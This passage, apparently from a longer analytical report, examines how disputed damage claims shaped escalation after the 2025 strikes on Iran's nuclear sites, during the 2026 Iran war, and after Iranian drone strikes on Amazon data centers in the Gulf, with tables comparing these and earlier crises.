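Iran has long said that it enriches uranium only for civilian purposes. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 7 of these atoms in every 1,000. To reach 60 percent, centrifuges have to remove about 988 of the other 993. Removing about four more raises the share close to 90 percent, the level usually associated with weapons. Because so little sorting remains at 60 percent, a fairly small plant can finish it.

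Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency treats 42 kilograms at that level as roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock could in principle have supplied about ten bombs.

Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22. American bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and two on the larger plant at Natanz. A submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium and kept part of its stock in tunnels. The American attack took less than half an hour, and Trump said it had obliterated the sites.

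Iran responded the next day by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving advance warning. CNN pointed out during the attack that the base was publicly known to have been empty for days and that the target was largely symbolic. Iran probably used shorter-range missiles that could not have reached Israel, so the attack used up little of its remaining deterrent. Iranian officials stressed that the number of missiles matched the number of bombs the Americans had dropped.

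The United States said its defenses had stopped all but one missile, which was heading somewhere harmless. In July, after satellite photographs showed that a dome over communications equipment was gone, the Pentagon acknowledged that one missile had hit the base. As in 2020, the first American account reported less harm than the later one, and the correction came when it no longer mattered much.

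The outcome at Al Udeid depended less on doubt about the damage than the outcome at al-Asad had. Iran chose a reply that would count as a success if the missiles were simply launched, at a base where they were unlikely to kill anyone. In terms of the condition set out earlier, Iran needed to do very little damage and the United States could tolerate somewhat more, so both could have claimed success even if inspectors at the base had verified the damage.

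Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran that evening. It took effect on June 24, held despite violations by both sides in the first hours, and ended the Twelve-Day War. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Israelis that they had won a historic victory and removed the threat of an Iranian bomb. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that its forces had made Israel accept defeat and stop. Two days later the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that the Americans had achieved nothing and that the attack on Al Udeid had been a slap in their face, as he had said of the attack on al-Asad.

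### Months or years

On the day the ceasefire took effect, American news outlets reported a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency judged that the bombs had damaged the three sites without destroying them and had delayed the program by only a few months. The White House called the assessment wrong, and other agencies soon published more favorable estimates.

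| Who | Harm to the sites | Harm to the program |
|---|---|---|
| General Dan Caine, top US officer, June 22 | "extremely severe damage and destruction" at all three | too early to judge |
| Leaked US intelligence estimate, June 24 | damaged, not destroyed | a few months' delay |
| CIA director, June 25 | several key facilities destroyed | years to rebuild |
| Israel's atomic energy commission, June 25 | Fordow no longer usable | many years' delay |
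| Head of the IAEA, late June | "enormous damage" | some enrichment possible within months |
| Pentagon, early July | severe | about two years' delay |
| Iran | at first "quite superficial", within days "significant and serious" | knowledge and program intact |

The dispute over damage to the sites soon narrowed. Within a week Iran's foreign minister had conceded serious damage, and by July hardly any official still claimed that the buildings were in good condition. The leaked estimate differed from the CIA's view on whether the underground halls had survived. Satellite pictures could not settle that question because they showed holes in the mountainside but not the damage inside, as with the small holes in the hangar roof.

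Estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear capability continued to range from a few months to many years. The Pentagon and the IAEA could both have been right, because part of the gap came from officials timing different things. Rebuilding plants on the scale of Natanz and Fordow could plausibly take two years, while setting up enough centrifuges to enrich some uranium could plausibly take a few months. A country that already has uranium enriched to 60 percent doesn't need a large plant to make enough material for a bomb.

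The rest of the gap arose because nobody outside Iran knew where all the uranium was, how many spare centrifuges Iran had, or whether its leaders now wanted a bomb more than before. The uranium travels in containers small enough to move by road, and according to reports after the strikes, much of it was in an underground store that the bombs had not damaged.

The order of events suggests that this doubt did not help end the fighting. Trump announced the ceasefire before the leak, when his claim of obliteration was about two days old and no published assessment contradicted it. The doubt may have been more useful afterwards. His own intelligence service's report that the program had been delayed by only months gave Trump an obvious reason to bomb again. He attacked the report instead, with some credibility because the CIA had reached a different conclusion.

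Iran then kept the question open by barring inspectors from the bombed sites, though it let them visit sites the war had not touched. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the IAEA wrote rules for inspecting facilities after a military attack. He also wanted the IAEA to condemn the strikes. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA could not confirm whether enrichment had stopped or what had happened to the stockpile, but it reported no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

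Pakistan's delay in opening the madrasa had probably suited India. Iran's refusal instead gave Iran something to bargain with, since it could offer to dilute or export uranium that nobody had accounted for. The secrecy also left Iran unable to disprove an accusation that it was rebuilding.

### What the doubt had to do with the war of 2026

That accusation came on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing the program. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Trump said in his address that day, printed in full in AP's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), that in June "we obliterated the regime's nuclear program" and, moments later, that Iran had "attempted to rebuild" it.

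The two statements don't formally contradict each other, so Trump could go to war over the program again without admitting that the first attack had fallen short. He could blame Iran for any danger that remained. The White House (2026) took the same approach in its March 2 letter to Congress, which says that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons "despite the success" of the June operation.

Trump gave many other reasons in the address. He promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to stop its allied militias from attacking American forces. He mentioned Iran's killing of protesters that winter and called on Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. He also said that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States, although the Defense Intelligence Agency did not expect Iran to have such missiles before 2035.

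Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another explanation, saying that Washington struck first because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then have hit American bases. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said he had seen no evidence that Iran was about to attack the United States, and concluded that Israel had in effect made the decision. Trump, whom Netanyahu had lobbied for months, rejected this and said of the Israelis that he "might have forced their hands". Critics have proposed other motives, including Iran's oil and a wish to distract Americans from trouble at home. These motives are hard to test, and none of them depends on Iran's nuclear program having survived.

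The first attacks don't seem to have concentrated on finding or destroying hidden uranium, as would be expected if fear of it had been the main cause. The letter to Congress lists missile sites, air defenses, command posts and equipment for laying sea mines, but no nuclear facility. These were only examples, so the omission is suggestive at most. The two allies also struck Natanz on the day the letter was signed. On April 2 Trump said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground. Less than a week later he said the United States would dig it up with Iran's help. In May Netanyahu said the war was not over, partly because the uranium still had to be secured.

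The dispute over the June damage probably contributed to the war without being enough to cause it. It gave people who already wanted another attack an accusation that neither Iran nor the IAEA could refute. Israel's worry about the stockpile looks more consistent than Washington's. But the wish to bring down a weakened Iranian government and destroy its missiles might have led to war even if every kilogram of uranium had been accounted for.

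It is also doubtful that proof would have kept the peace. If inspectors had entered the sites in the autumn of 2025 and found containers missing, the next attack might have come sooner. Finding the uranium buried beyond recovery would have removed one of the strongest arguments for another attack, but Iran had reason to think it would then lose its best bargaining chip.

### Two victories in April

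Iran answered the February attack with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, where some hit cloud data centers. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. On March 6 Trump wrote that there would be no deal except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". By Fearon's reasoning, this demand should have carried a high audience cost. On April 7 he threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", but later that day he agreed to a two-week truce that Pakistan had arranged.

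Both governments declared victory. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth claiming a "decisive military victory". "Iran begged for this ceasefire," he added, "and we all know it." Iran said it had forced the United States to accept a ten-point plan that included the end of all sanctions and an American withdrawal from bases across the region, though Trump had called the plan only a "workable basis on which to negotiate". Government supporters celebrated in Tehran.

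By then it was clear that Iran had lost much of its leadership and its navy, but that its government had survived and could still close the strait. As in India and Pakistan the year before, each side based its claim of victory on the part of the war that had gone well for it. The ambiguity concerned what they had agreed to more than the physical damage. Iran released several versions of its ten points, and the Persian and English texts differed. Pakistan's prime minister said that the truce covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah, an armed group allied with Iran. Israel and the United States said it did not.

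The April truce was vague about what each side had to do immediately, so the disagreement surfaced within hours. Israel launched its heaviest wave of strikes on Lebanon since the war began, and Iran again halted traffic through the strait. The ambiguity in the American letter to China in 2001 was easier to sustain because it concerned the past, and two governments can disagree for decades about who caused a collision.

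Talks in Islamabad failed within days. The United States blockaded Iran's ports but extended the truce indefinitely, and on June 17 the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials read reporters a draft under which Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). CNA's *Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal, says US* (2026) reported that the officials called this "a major, major win for the United States of America".

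A promise to dilute uranium is hard to leave vague, because someone has to find and measure the uranium. Within a week, there was disagreement over when inspectors could return. Vice President Vance announced that Iran would invite them back, calling this "the first step in permanently ending a nuclear weapons programme", according to AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). Two days later the head of the IAEA indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials said that after such a long gap in monitoring, everything would depend on how much access the inspectors got.

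Shooting had meanwhile resumed around the strait. On June 28 the two governments agreed to meet again, let ships pass and stop what RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* called "tit-for-tat attacks". Iran then attacked merchant ships, the United States carried out punitive strikes, and on July 8 the ceasefire collapsed. The American strikes gradually turned into a campaign to break Iran's hold on the strait.

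In November Trump's party lost control of Congress in a landslide. Many observers attributed the defeat partly to the war and the rise in fuel prices it had caused. If so, voters were punishing Trump for fighting, and there is little sign that they were also punishing him for settling in April for less than unconditional surrender. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported on November 9 that Trump was giving his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. In early December the crisis in the strait continued, and the two governments still had no final agreement.

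## The Gulf in 2026: data centers hit in war

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Within a day, drones had hit a second Amazon site there and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were the first confirmed military strikes on a large cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage over the internet.

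Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers are the closest precedent so far for a strike on a rival's AI data centers, but the resemblance is limited. Amazon's sites served commercial customers and stood in third countries. Iran hit them during a much larger war, and neither Iran nor the two host countries had nuclear weapons. The strikes are better evidence of how quickly the facts about a damaged data center become public, and of who tries to shape them.

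Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Each region contains several availability zones, which The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* describes as physically separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networking. A customer who runs the same software in two zones should be able to keep working if one fails.

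### From "objects" to drones

The first drone hit at about 12:30 UTC, or 4:30 in the afternoon in the UAE. Twenty-one minutes later, AWS (2026) reported unspecified "issues" in its public status log. At 13:19 it blamed "a localized power issue" in one zone. More than four hours after that, it wrote that "objects" had struck the data center, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters had shut off the power and the generators, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn them back on.

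That evening Amazon would neither confirm nor deny to Reuters that retaliatory strikes had caused the damage, according to The Stack. When 404 Media asked about the cause, Amazon referred its reporters to the Amazon status page. 404 Media titled its article *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, but Amazon later said that drones had caused the damage.

Amazon reported errors in one of its Bahrain zones at 05:56 UTC on March 2, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the Bahrain log. Three minutes later it reported new trouble in the UAE, where a second zone was failing. It called both problems localized power issues, although it had known since the previous day that something had hit the first UAE site and set it on fire.

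Amazon did not mention drones until 00:19 UTC on March 3, almost 36 hours after the first hit. It then said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In Bahrain, a drone had landed close enough to cause damage. According to Amazon's full statement, quoted in part by Chan (2026) of the Associated Press, the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting had caused water damage. Amazon did not say which country had launched the drones.

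The table gives Amazon's main statements in order.

| Date (UTC) | What Amazon said had happened | What it said about recovery |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, early afternoon | a localized power issue in one UAE zone | several hours |
| March 1, 17:41 | "objects" hit the site and started a fire | several hours |
| March 2, morning | localized power issues in a second UAE zone and in Bahrain | many hours |
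| March 2, 14:22 | no new cause | at least a day |
| March 3, 00:19 | drones hit two UAE sites and damaged one in Bahrain | "prolonged" |
| April 30 | damage from the conflict in both regions | several months |
| September 15 | damage in Bahrain beyond what its services can withstand | data in Bahrain and one UAE zone lost for good |

Amazon's use of the word "objects" looks like caution. According to 404 Media, Emirati forces said Iran had attacked the country with 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones, so Amazon's staff can't have had many explanations in mind other than the attack. But a drone, a missile and a falling piece of an interceptor can all start a fire, and the company may have wanted to inspect the building before saying which had hit it. It also had a commercial reason to avoid mentioning the war for as long as it could.

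Even so, 36 hours is fast. India took more than three weeks to admit that it had lost any aircraft in May 2025.

### The customers noticed first

Amazon could not have kept the outage secret, because other companies' products had stopped working. Snowflake, a data company that rents Amazon's machines, posted the first entry in its public incident log, *AWS* (2026), at 13:33 UTC on March 1, about an hour after the strike. It later put the start of the trouble at 12:25, which fits Amazon's estimate of when the objects hit. StatusGator, which tracks outages, counted 92 online services that publicly acknowledged disruption.

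These customers knew that service had stopped, but not why. Snowflake was still describing a "power outage" on the evening of March 2, a day after Amazon had written about objects and fire. Outsiders therefore learned about the capability damage before the site damage, whereas at Balakot and Fordow the evidence of site damage came first. A cloud region's thousands of paying users find out within minutes that it has failed, but a training cluster may have only one user, its owner, who has no need to tell anyone.

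The log also shows that a little physical damage can be enough to stop a data center. After the drone hit the first site, firefighters switched off the generators, and the water they used caused some of the damage. Someone looking at a scorched roof from above could not have told whether the machines underneath were wrecked or had only lost power.

The second hit in the UAE did far more harm than the first. Amazon had designed S3, the storage service on which many of its other services depend, to survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally through the night of March 1 with one zone down. When the second of the region's three zones failed, customers' attempts to save and retrieve data began failing at high rates, and nobody could start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. On March 2 AWS told customers to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

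Two strikes that might have looked equally severe in a photograph had very different effects. An attacker who did not know how the owner had spread its data across buildings would have struggled to predict the difference, or to recognize it afterwards without the customers' complaints.

Software fixes restored some service before the buildings were repaired. By March 3, customers in the UAE could save new files and read them back, but many of their older files were still unavailable. Later that day Amazon stopped posting public updates on either region and began messaging affected customers privately. It said it now understood "the immediate phase" better. It posted its next public update eight weeks later.

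### Bahrain's unnamed company

On April 1 an Iranian strike started another fire in Bahrain. The interior ministry said crews were putting out a blaze "in a facility of a company as a result of the Iranian aggression", according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The ministry did not name the company or describe the damage, and Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

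The *Financial Times* supplied the name, reporting that Iran had hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, which manages Amazon's systems there, according to Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* placed the site in Hamala. The ministry had good reason to blame Iran, which was bombing the country, but less reason to publicize that Bahrain could not protect a valued foreign investor's equipment.

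Two days later, India's public broadcaster described the effect as "temporary disruption" in News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). MongoDB, a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud, had already published a better account in its log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On the afternoon of April 1, it reported that its customers' systems in Bahrain were "currently not operational". They could not be moved or backed up, and MongoDB had no way to recover data stored only there.

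In the same log, MongoDB was still reporting trouble in only one Bahrain zone on March 25. By the next evening, six days before the Batelco fire, it was warning that its systems anywhere in the region might not work normally. Reuters had also reported in March that drone activity had disrupted the region. Amazon said only that the region "has been disrupted as a result of the ongoing conflict". Something evidently went wrong in late March that none of the official accounts explain, so the April strike may have knocked out a region that was already failing.

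Amazon took much longer to acknowledge the April damage than the March damage. On April 30 it announced that both regions would need months of repair, but a spokesperson said the update related to the problems in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In its September statement, Amazon said that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April and that this loss had made the whole region unavailable, but it wrote of a "disruption" rather than a strike.

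### The Oracle building in Dubai

Iran's next claim was harder to support. On April 2, posts on the social network X, citing the Revolutionary Guards, said Iran had struck a data center in Dubai belonging to Oracle, another large American cloud company. The same day, Dubai's government media office called the reports baseless and "fake news", according to the radio station Hit 96.7 (2026), and told the public to rely on official sources. Khaleej Times' *'Fake news': Dubai clarifies reports of Iranian strike on Oracle data centre* (2026) added that fabricated claims create panic, which is itself a weapon in wartime.

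On April 4 the same office confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. It called the incident minor and said nobody was hurt, according to The Tribune's *UAE*.

The two statements could both be true, though the first may have been false. The first denied a strike on a data center, while the second concerned debris on the outside of a building that housed Oracle's offices. Iran may also have attacked again between April 2 and April 4. Neither statement is evidence that anything happened to Oracle's computers. A better test would have been whether Oracle's customers lost service, as Amazon's had.

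Dubai had used much the same words before. On March 13 an AFP correspondent heard a double blast that shook buildings in the center of the city and saw a large cloud of black smoke. The media office said that debris from a "successful interception" had caused a minor incident on a facade, according to L'Orient Today's *Dubai building hit by debris from attack* (2026). This wording presents damage as proof that the defenses worked. It may often have been accurate, since by then the UAE had intercepted more than 1,500 drones and nearly 300 missiles, and interceptions scatter debris. But officials could use the same wording for any incident, so outsiders could learn little from it about what had happened in a particular case.

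After April 4, Iran could point to a damaged Oracle building, and Dubai could say it had stopped the attack. These rival claims resemble those over Balakot, but they probably did little to reduce tensions. Unlike Pakistan in 2016, the UAE had already acknowledged that it was under attack, so denying one more hit could not have relieved much pressure to respond. Dubai was more likely trying to reassure residents and investors, because its economy depends on its reputation as a safe place to live and do business.

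### What Amazon lost

On April 30 AWS described the Bahrain region as "currently unavailable" and the UAE region as unable to support customers reliably. It suspended billing in both. It had already waived all usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to the news site SOURCE // NEWS.

The $150 million covers lost charges, but not new buildings and machines or customers' own losses. It still suggests that these regions were a small part of Amazon's business. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so $150 million is about 1 percent of a month's revenue. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Few governments could replace two lost clusters as easily.

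The number of services listed as affected is a poor measure of the recovery. Early reports gave about 60 across the two countries. At the end of April the status page listed 37 in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By November AWS was listing well over 100 in each region as disrupted since the first days of March. The count probably rose because Amazon changed what it listed, not because services had recovered by April and then failed again.

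Anyone relying on status labels could also wrongly conclude that the effects of Iran's strikes had ended. Pingoru, an automated tracker, recorded the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, when the region was down. On September 3 MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved to tidy up its status page, but wrote in the same entry that "the issue actually remains ongoing".

In its final assessment on September 15, Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone that Iran had hit, as Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported. The company was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. Amazon had said in March that one of those was working normally, but by September it listed that zone as affected without explaining why.

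Most customers had moved to other regions by then. In Bahrain, most left between the first damage in March and the loss of the second zone in April, because Amazon had urged them to go. The strikes therefore left Amazon unable to operate in Bahrain but did much less lasting harm to its customers there. Businesses that had kept everything in one place lost their data, while the rest had copies elsewhere and lost time and money.

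In mid-November 2026, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which republishes Amazon's status feed, still showed a major outage in both the UAE and Bahrain regions. Amazon was replacing equipment in the UAE but had not published a completion date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Amazon took a day and a half to name the weapon and six and a half months to say how much was permanently lost. It owned the buildings, employed the engineers and had no enemy to deceive about its losses. If Amazon needed that long, an attacker abroad would have struggled to assess the damage reliably in the first week. But Amazon was working in a war zone, and it may have known the extent of the loss well before publishing it.

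### Destroying a data center that was already down

Iran claimed another success against Amazon in July, after the ceasefire collapsed. Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards, reported that several cruise missiles had destroyed the company's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (The Jerusalem Post, *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*). Bahrain confirmed that it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say what Iran had aimed at or hit. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

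Three days later the Guards said they had destroyed the one remaining Amazon building in Bahrain, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне*, 2026).

In March, people could tell within minutes from the outage that something was wrong. Amazon's Bahrain region had been down since April, so customers had no way to notice whether the July missiles hit it. In its September statement, Amazon mentioned damage only in March and April. Either the July missiles did not reach their target, or they wrecked machines that were already useless and Amazon saw no reason to tell its customers.

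This gave Iran an ideal claim of victory. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) shows that the story reached the technology press abroad, and Amazon had little to gain by disputing it. An attacker that wants headlines can get them by bombing a data center that is already out of service, but one that needs to slow a rival's AI program has to hit a working data center and would want to know whether it had.

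### Iran's reasons and the missing escalation

Iran gave different reasons for the attacks at different times. The Guards said they had attacked Amazon in March because it supported the American military, according to Haranas. In April they said they were targeting data centers that served "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, as News On AIR reported. By July the reason was retaliation for American strikes on the building site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain was no longer working when the Guards attacked it in July.

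It is hard to check whether the Gulf sites hosted any work for the American military, because cloud companies do not publish what each customer runs where. The March hits were probably deliberate all the same. Drones hit two separate Amazon sites in the UAE about 17 hours apart, and struck close to a third in Bahrain at nearly the same time as the second. With hundreds of drones in the air, one might have hit an Amazon building by chance, but all three strikes are much less likely to have been accidental.

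Shortly before the April strike, Iran named 18 companies it would target in the region. According to MEA Tech Watch, the list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a very large AI data center that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with Oracle and Nvidia among the partners. That threat comes closer to MAIM than anything Iran did to Amazon, because the site's purpose is advanced AI. But Iran was trying to hurt the United States and its partners during a war, and it did not present the threat as a way to stop a dangerous AI project.

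No government appears to have treated damage to a data center as a reason to escalate. The United States agreed to a truce on April 7, six days after the strike in Bahrain. When American bombing resumed in July, US Central Command said it was attacking the forces Iran used against commercial shipping, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim. Bahrain condemned Iranian aggression in general, and Dubai played down its damage. No leader had made a well-known promise to defend Amazon's buildings, so leaders faced little audience cost, in Fearon's terms, for not retaliating.

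This silence is weak evidence that governments would tolerate such strikes in peacetime. The United States was already bombing Iran when the first drone hit Amazon, so it did not have to decide whether to go to war over the strike. Iran had also attacked airports, hotels and oil facilities by then, and the damage to a few server halls was a small part of the total. The losses fell on a private company that could move its customers elsewhere, and no government lost a strategic program. None of these reasons for restraint would apply if a peacetime strike destroyed a cluster that China or the United States was using to train its most advanced model.

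The clearest official response to the vulnerability of data centers came from the UAE, which by September was considering putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That would protect the machines, and it would also hide most of the damage from satellites if a bomb got through.

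## What the cases share, and whether disputed damage stopped the fighting

Most of the clashes described so far left something important in doubt, and most ended with both governments claiming success. This is limited evidence that doubt helped end the fighting, because governments hardly ever announce that they have lost and would probably have claimed success whatever had made them stop. If doubt about the damage did help, it should have existed before leaders decided to stop, and clashes without it should have been harder to end.

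In the table, "calm" means the time until the next serious incident between the same two sides.

| Case | What was unclear | What each side claimed | What else pushed toward stopping | How long the calm lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balakot, 2019 | whether the bombs killed anyone | India: many militants dead. Pakistan: no damage, and Indian jets shot down | American calls, the pilot's release | six years |
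| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | how many jets India lost, what Pakistan's last salvo hit | India: air bases struck at will. Pakistan: jets shot down, deterrence restored | American calls, fear of further escalation | 19 months by December 2026 |
| Belgrade, 1999 | whether the bombing was deliberate | US: a mistake. China: an attack that required punishment | apologies, payments, China's relative weakness | under two years |
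| Hainan, 2001 | who caused the collision | US: no wrongdoing. China: an apology received | the letter, China's trade and Olympic hopes | no deadly clash since |
| Al-Asad, January 2020 | how many Americans were hurt | Iran: 80 dead. US: no casualties | advance warning, no deaths | five years |
| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | how far the program had been set back | US: sites obliterated. Iran: nothing achieved | a mild, announced Iranian reply | eight months |
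| Gulf data centers, 2026 | what was lost for good | Iran: Amazon's hub destroyed. Dubai: a minor incident | the April truce in the wider war | about three months |

The calm did not last longer where the damage was less certain. It lasted longest after the Hainan collision, in which nobody disputed the losses. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear program, whose effects outsiders could not measure, it lasted only eight months. But seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and these rivalries differ in many other ways. The measure of calm also leaves out some continued fighting. Indian and Pakistani troops kept shooting at each other across the Line of Control until a ceasefire in February 2021, and militias allied with Iran kept attacking American bases in Iraq after January 2020.

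### Which claims needed the doubt

Under the condition set out at the start, both leaders can claim success if the highest believable damage is enough for the attacker (H ≥ A) and the lowest is small enough for the defender to dismiss (L ≤ D). One test of how much the doubt mattered is whether both claims would have survived if inspectors had published the true figure.

| Attack | Could both sides claim success at the time? | And with the damage verified? | Did the exchange stop there? |
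|---|---|---|---|
| India near Balakot, February 26, 2019 | yes | no, India's claim would have failed | no |
| India's first strikes, May 7, 2025 | probably | probably | no |
| India on the air bases, May 10, 2025 | yes | yes | yes |
| US bombing of the embassy in Belgrade | the US wanted no credit | no change, the deaths were known | yes |
| Collision off Hainan | neither wanted credit | no change, the losses were known | yes |
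| Iran at al-Asad | yes | no, Iran's 80 dead would have vanished | yes |
| US on Iran's nuclear sites | yes | depends on what inspectors found | no, Iran fired at Al Udeid |
| Iran at Al Udeid | yes | yes | yes, for eight months |
| Iran on Amazon's sites, March 2026 | yes | yes | no, the wider war continued |

Al-Asad is the only attack in this table where a claim clearly depended on doubt about the damage and the exchange then stopped. At Balakot the claims depended on doubt just as much, and Pakistan struck back the next morning. Doubt may have helped Modi accept the ending two days later, after India had lost a jet, but that would be a smaller effect than calming the crisis when it began.

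In the Belgrade case, the two governments found an exit without any dispute about damage. The death toll of three was undisputed, so L and H were equal, and the United States was not trying to claim a success, so A was zero. The exit therefore depended on D, the amount of harm that China's government could accept without retaliating by force. Clinton's apologies and the later payments raised D, as the "very sorry" letter did after Hainan. Governments can therefore satisfy the condition in at least two ways, by keeping the damage uncertain or by making a known amount of damage easier to accept.

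The condition is hard to test because nobody can observe A and D in advance. If we infer that the damage exceeded Pakistan's D because it fought on after May 7, and that the damage didn't because it stopped on May 10, we make the condition true by definition. Official statements give some independent evidence. On May 9 Pakistan's military spokesman said that India should "take a hit" for the damage it had done, which suggests that the government wasn't preparing to dismiss the strikes. But governments also choose their statements to fit what they have already decided to do.

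### May 7 and the two nights after it

Pakistan kept fighting after May 7, 2025, even though it could already claim victory. It could boast of shooting down Indian jets, and it could choose the number because India refused to give one. Its leaders apparently continued because, as Clary argued for the Stimson Center, they thought the jets were not enough to restore deterrence. If so, they were worried about what India would conclude, and a claim of victory aimed at the Pakistani public couldn't settle that.

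A defender of the theory can answer that India had bombed the Punjab heartland and killed civilians, and that no number of downed Indian jets could make up for that with the Pakistani public. If so, a confirmed, spectacular success did not outweigh the harm, and it is hard to see why a disputed one would have done better.

Pakistan's denial that it was sending drones into India is a more direct problem. In Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025), Joshua White counts this denial among Pakistan's more sophisticated attempts to shape the news, because it raised real doubts about whether India's strikes were a response and whether they were proportionate. The denial also made the crisis worse, because India's reply looked unprovoked to Pakistanis who believed their army.

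In 2016, Pakistan denied an attack by India, not one of its own, and the denial helped end that crisis. Ambiguity can therefore calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what is in doubt.

These two nights do support the theory's claim that public stories matter. Retaliation that Pakistan kept secret did not satisfy people who wanted India punished. On the last night Pakistan was far more open. Pakistani media posted videos of missile launches, and after the ceasefire the military named the missiles it had used. People at home could see that their army had responded, although there was little visible evidence that it had hit much.

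### Mediators, nuclear weapons and limited aims

Outside mediation fits the timing of de-escalation in South Asia better than disputed damage does. In both 2019 and 2025, the worst hours ended soon after senior American officials called both capitals. The United States mediated in 2025 even though a Stimson Center essay on the 2019 crisis had predicted that mediation would be harder next time. The essay reasoned that Washington was preoccupied with China and Russia and that neither side saw any major power as neutral. Clary thinks another country could conceivably have carried the messages, but that none was as effective. He also notes that little is known about the others who tried. The Iranian and Saudi foreign ministers visited the region around the start of the fighting, but it is unclear whether either passed on anything important.

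Before the first strike, Pakistan prepared for talks by making its intelligence chief, Asim Malik, national security adviser, which gave his Indian counterpart, Doval, someone to talk to. Pakistani civilian officials then said the two advisers were in contact, while the military said there had been no direct talks. Pakistan may hardly have used the channel it created, which suggests that a channel does little until both governments want to stop fighting.

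Mediation cannot be the whole explanation either. No third country brokered the American settlements with China in 1999 and 2001. The confrontation over India's 2016 raid ended because India announced that the raid was over and Pakistan said that nothing had happened.

Fear of nuclear war is harder to test. India and Pakistan had the same weapons on May 7 as on May 10, so the weapons alone can't explain why the fighting stopped when it did. But the danger had grown by May 10. India had hit an air base next to Pakistan's military headquarters, and Pakistan had announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Indian media later reported that India had intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about an attack on their command systems, although that account makes India look good. Clary found less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises between the two countries,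 but he still thinks the weapons heavily influenced both sides' choices.

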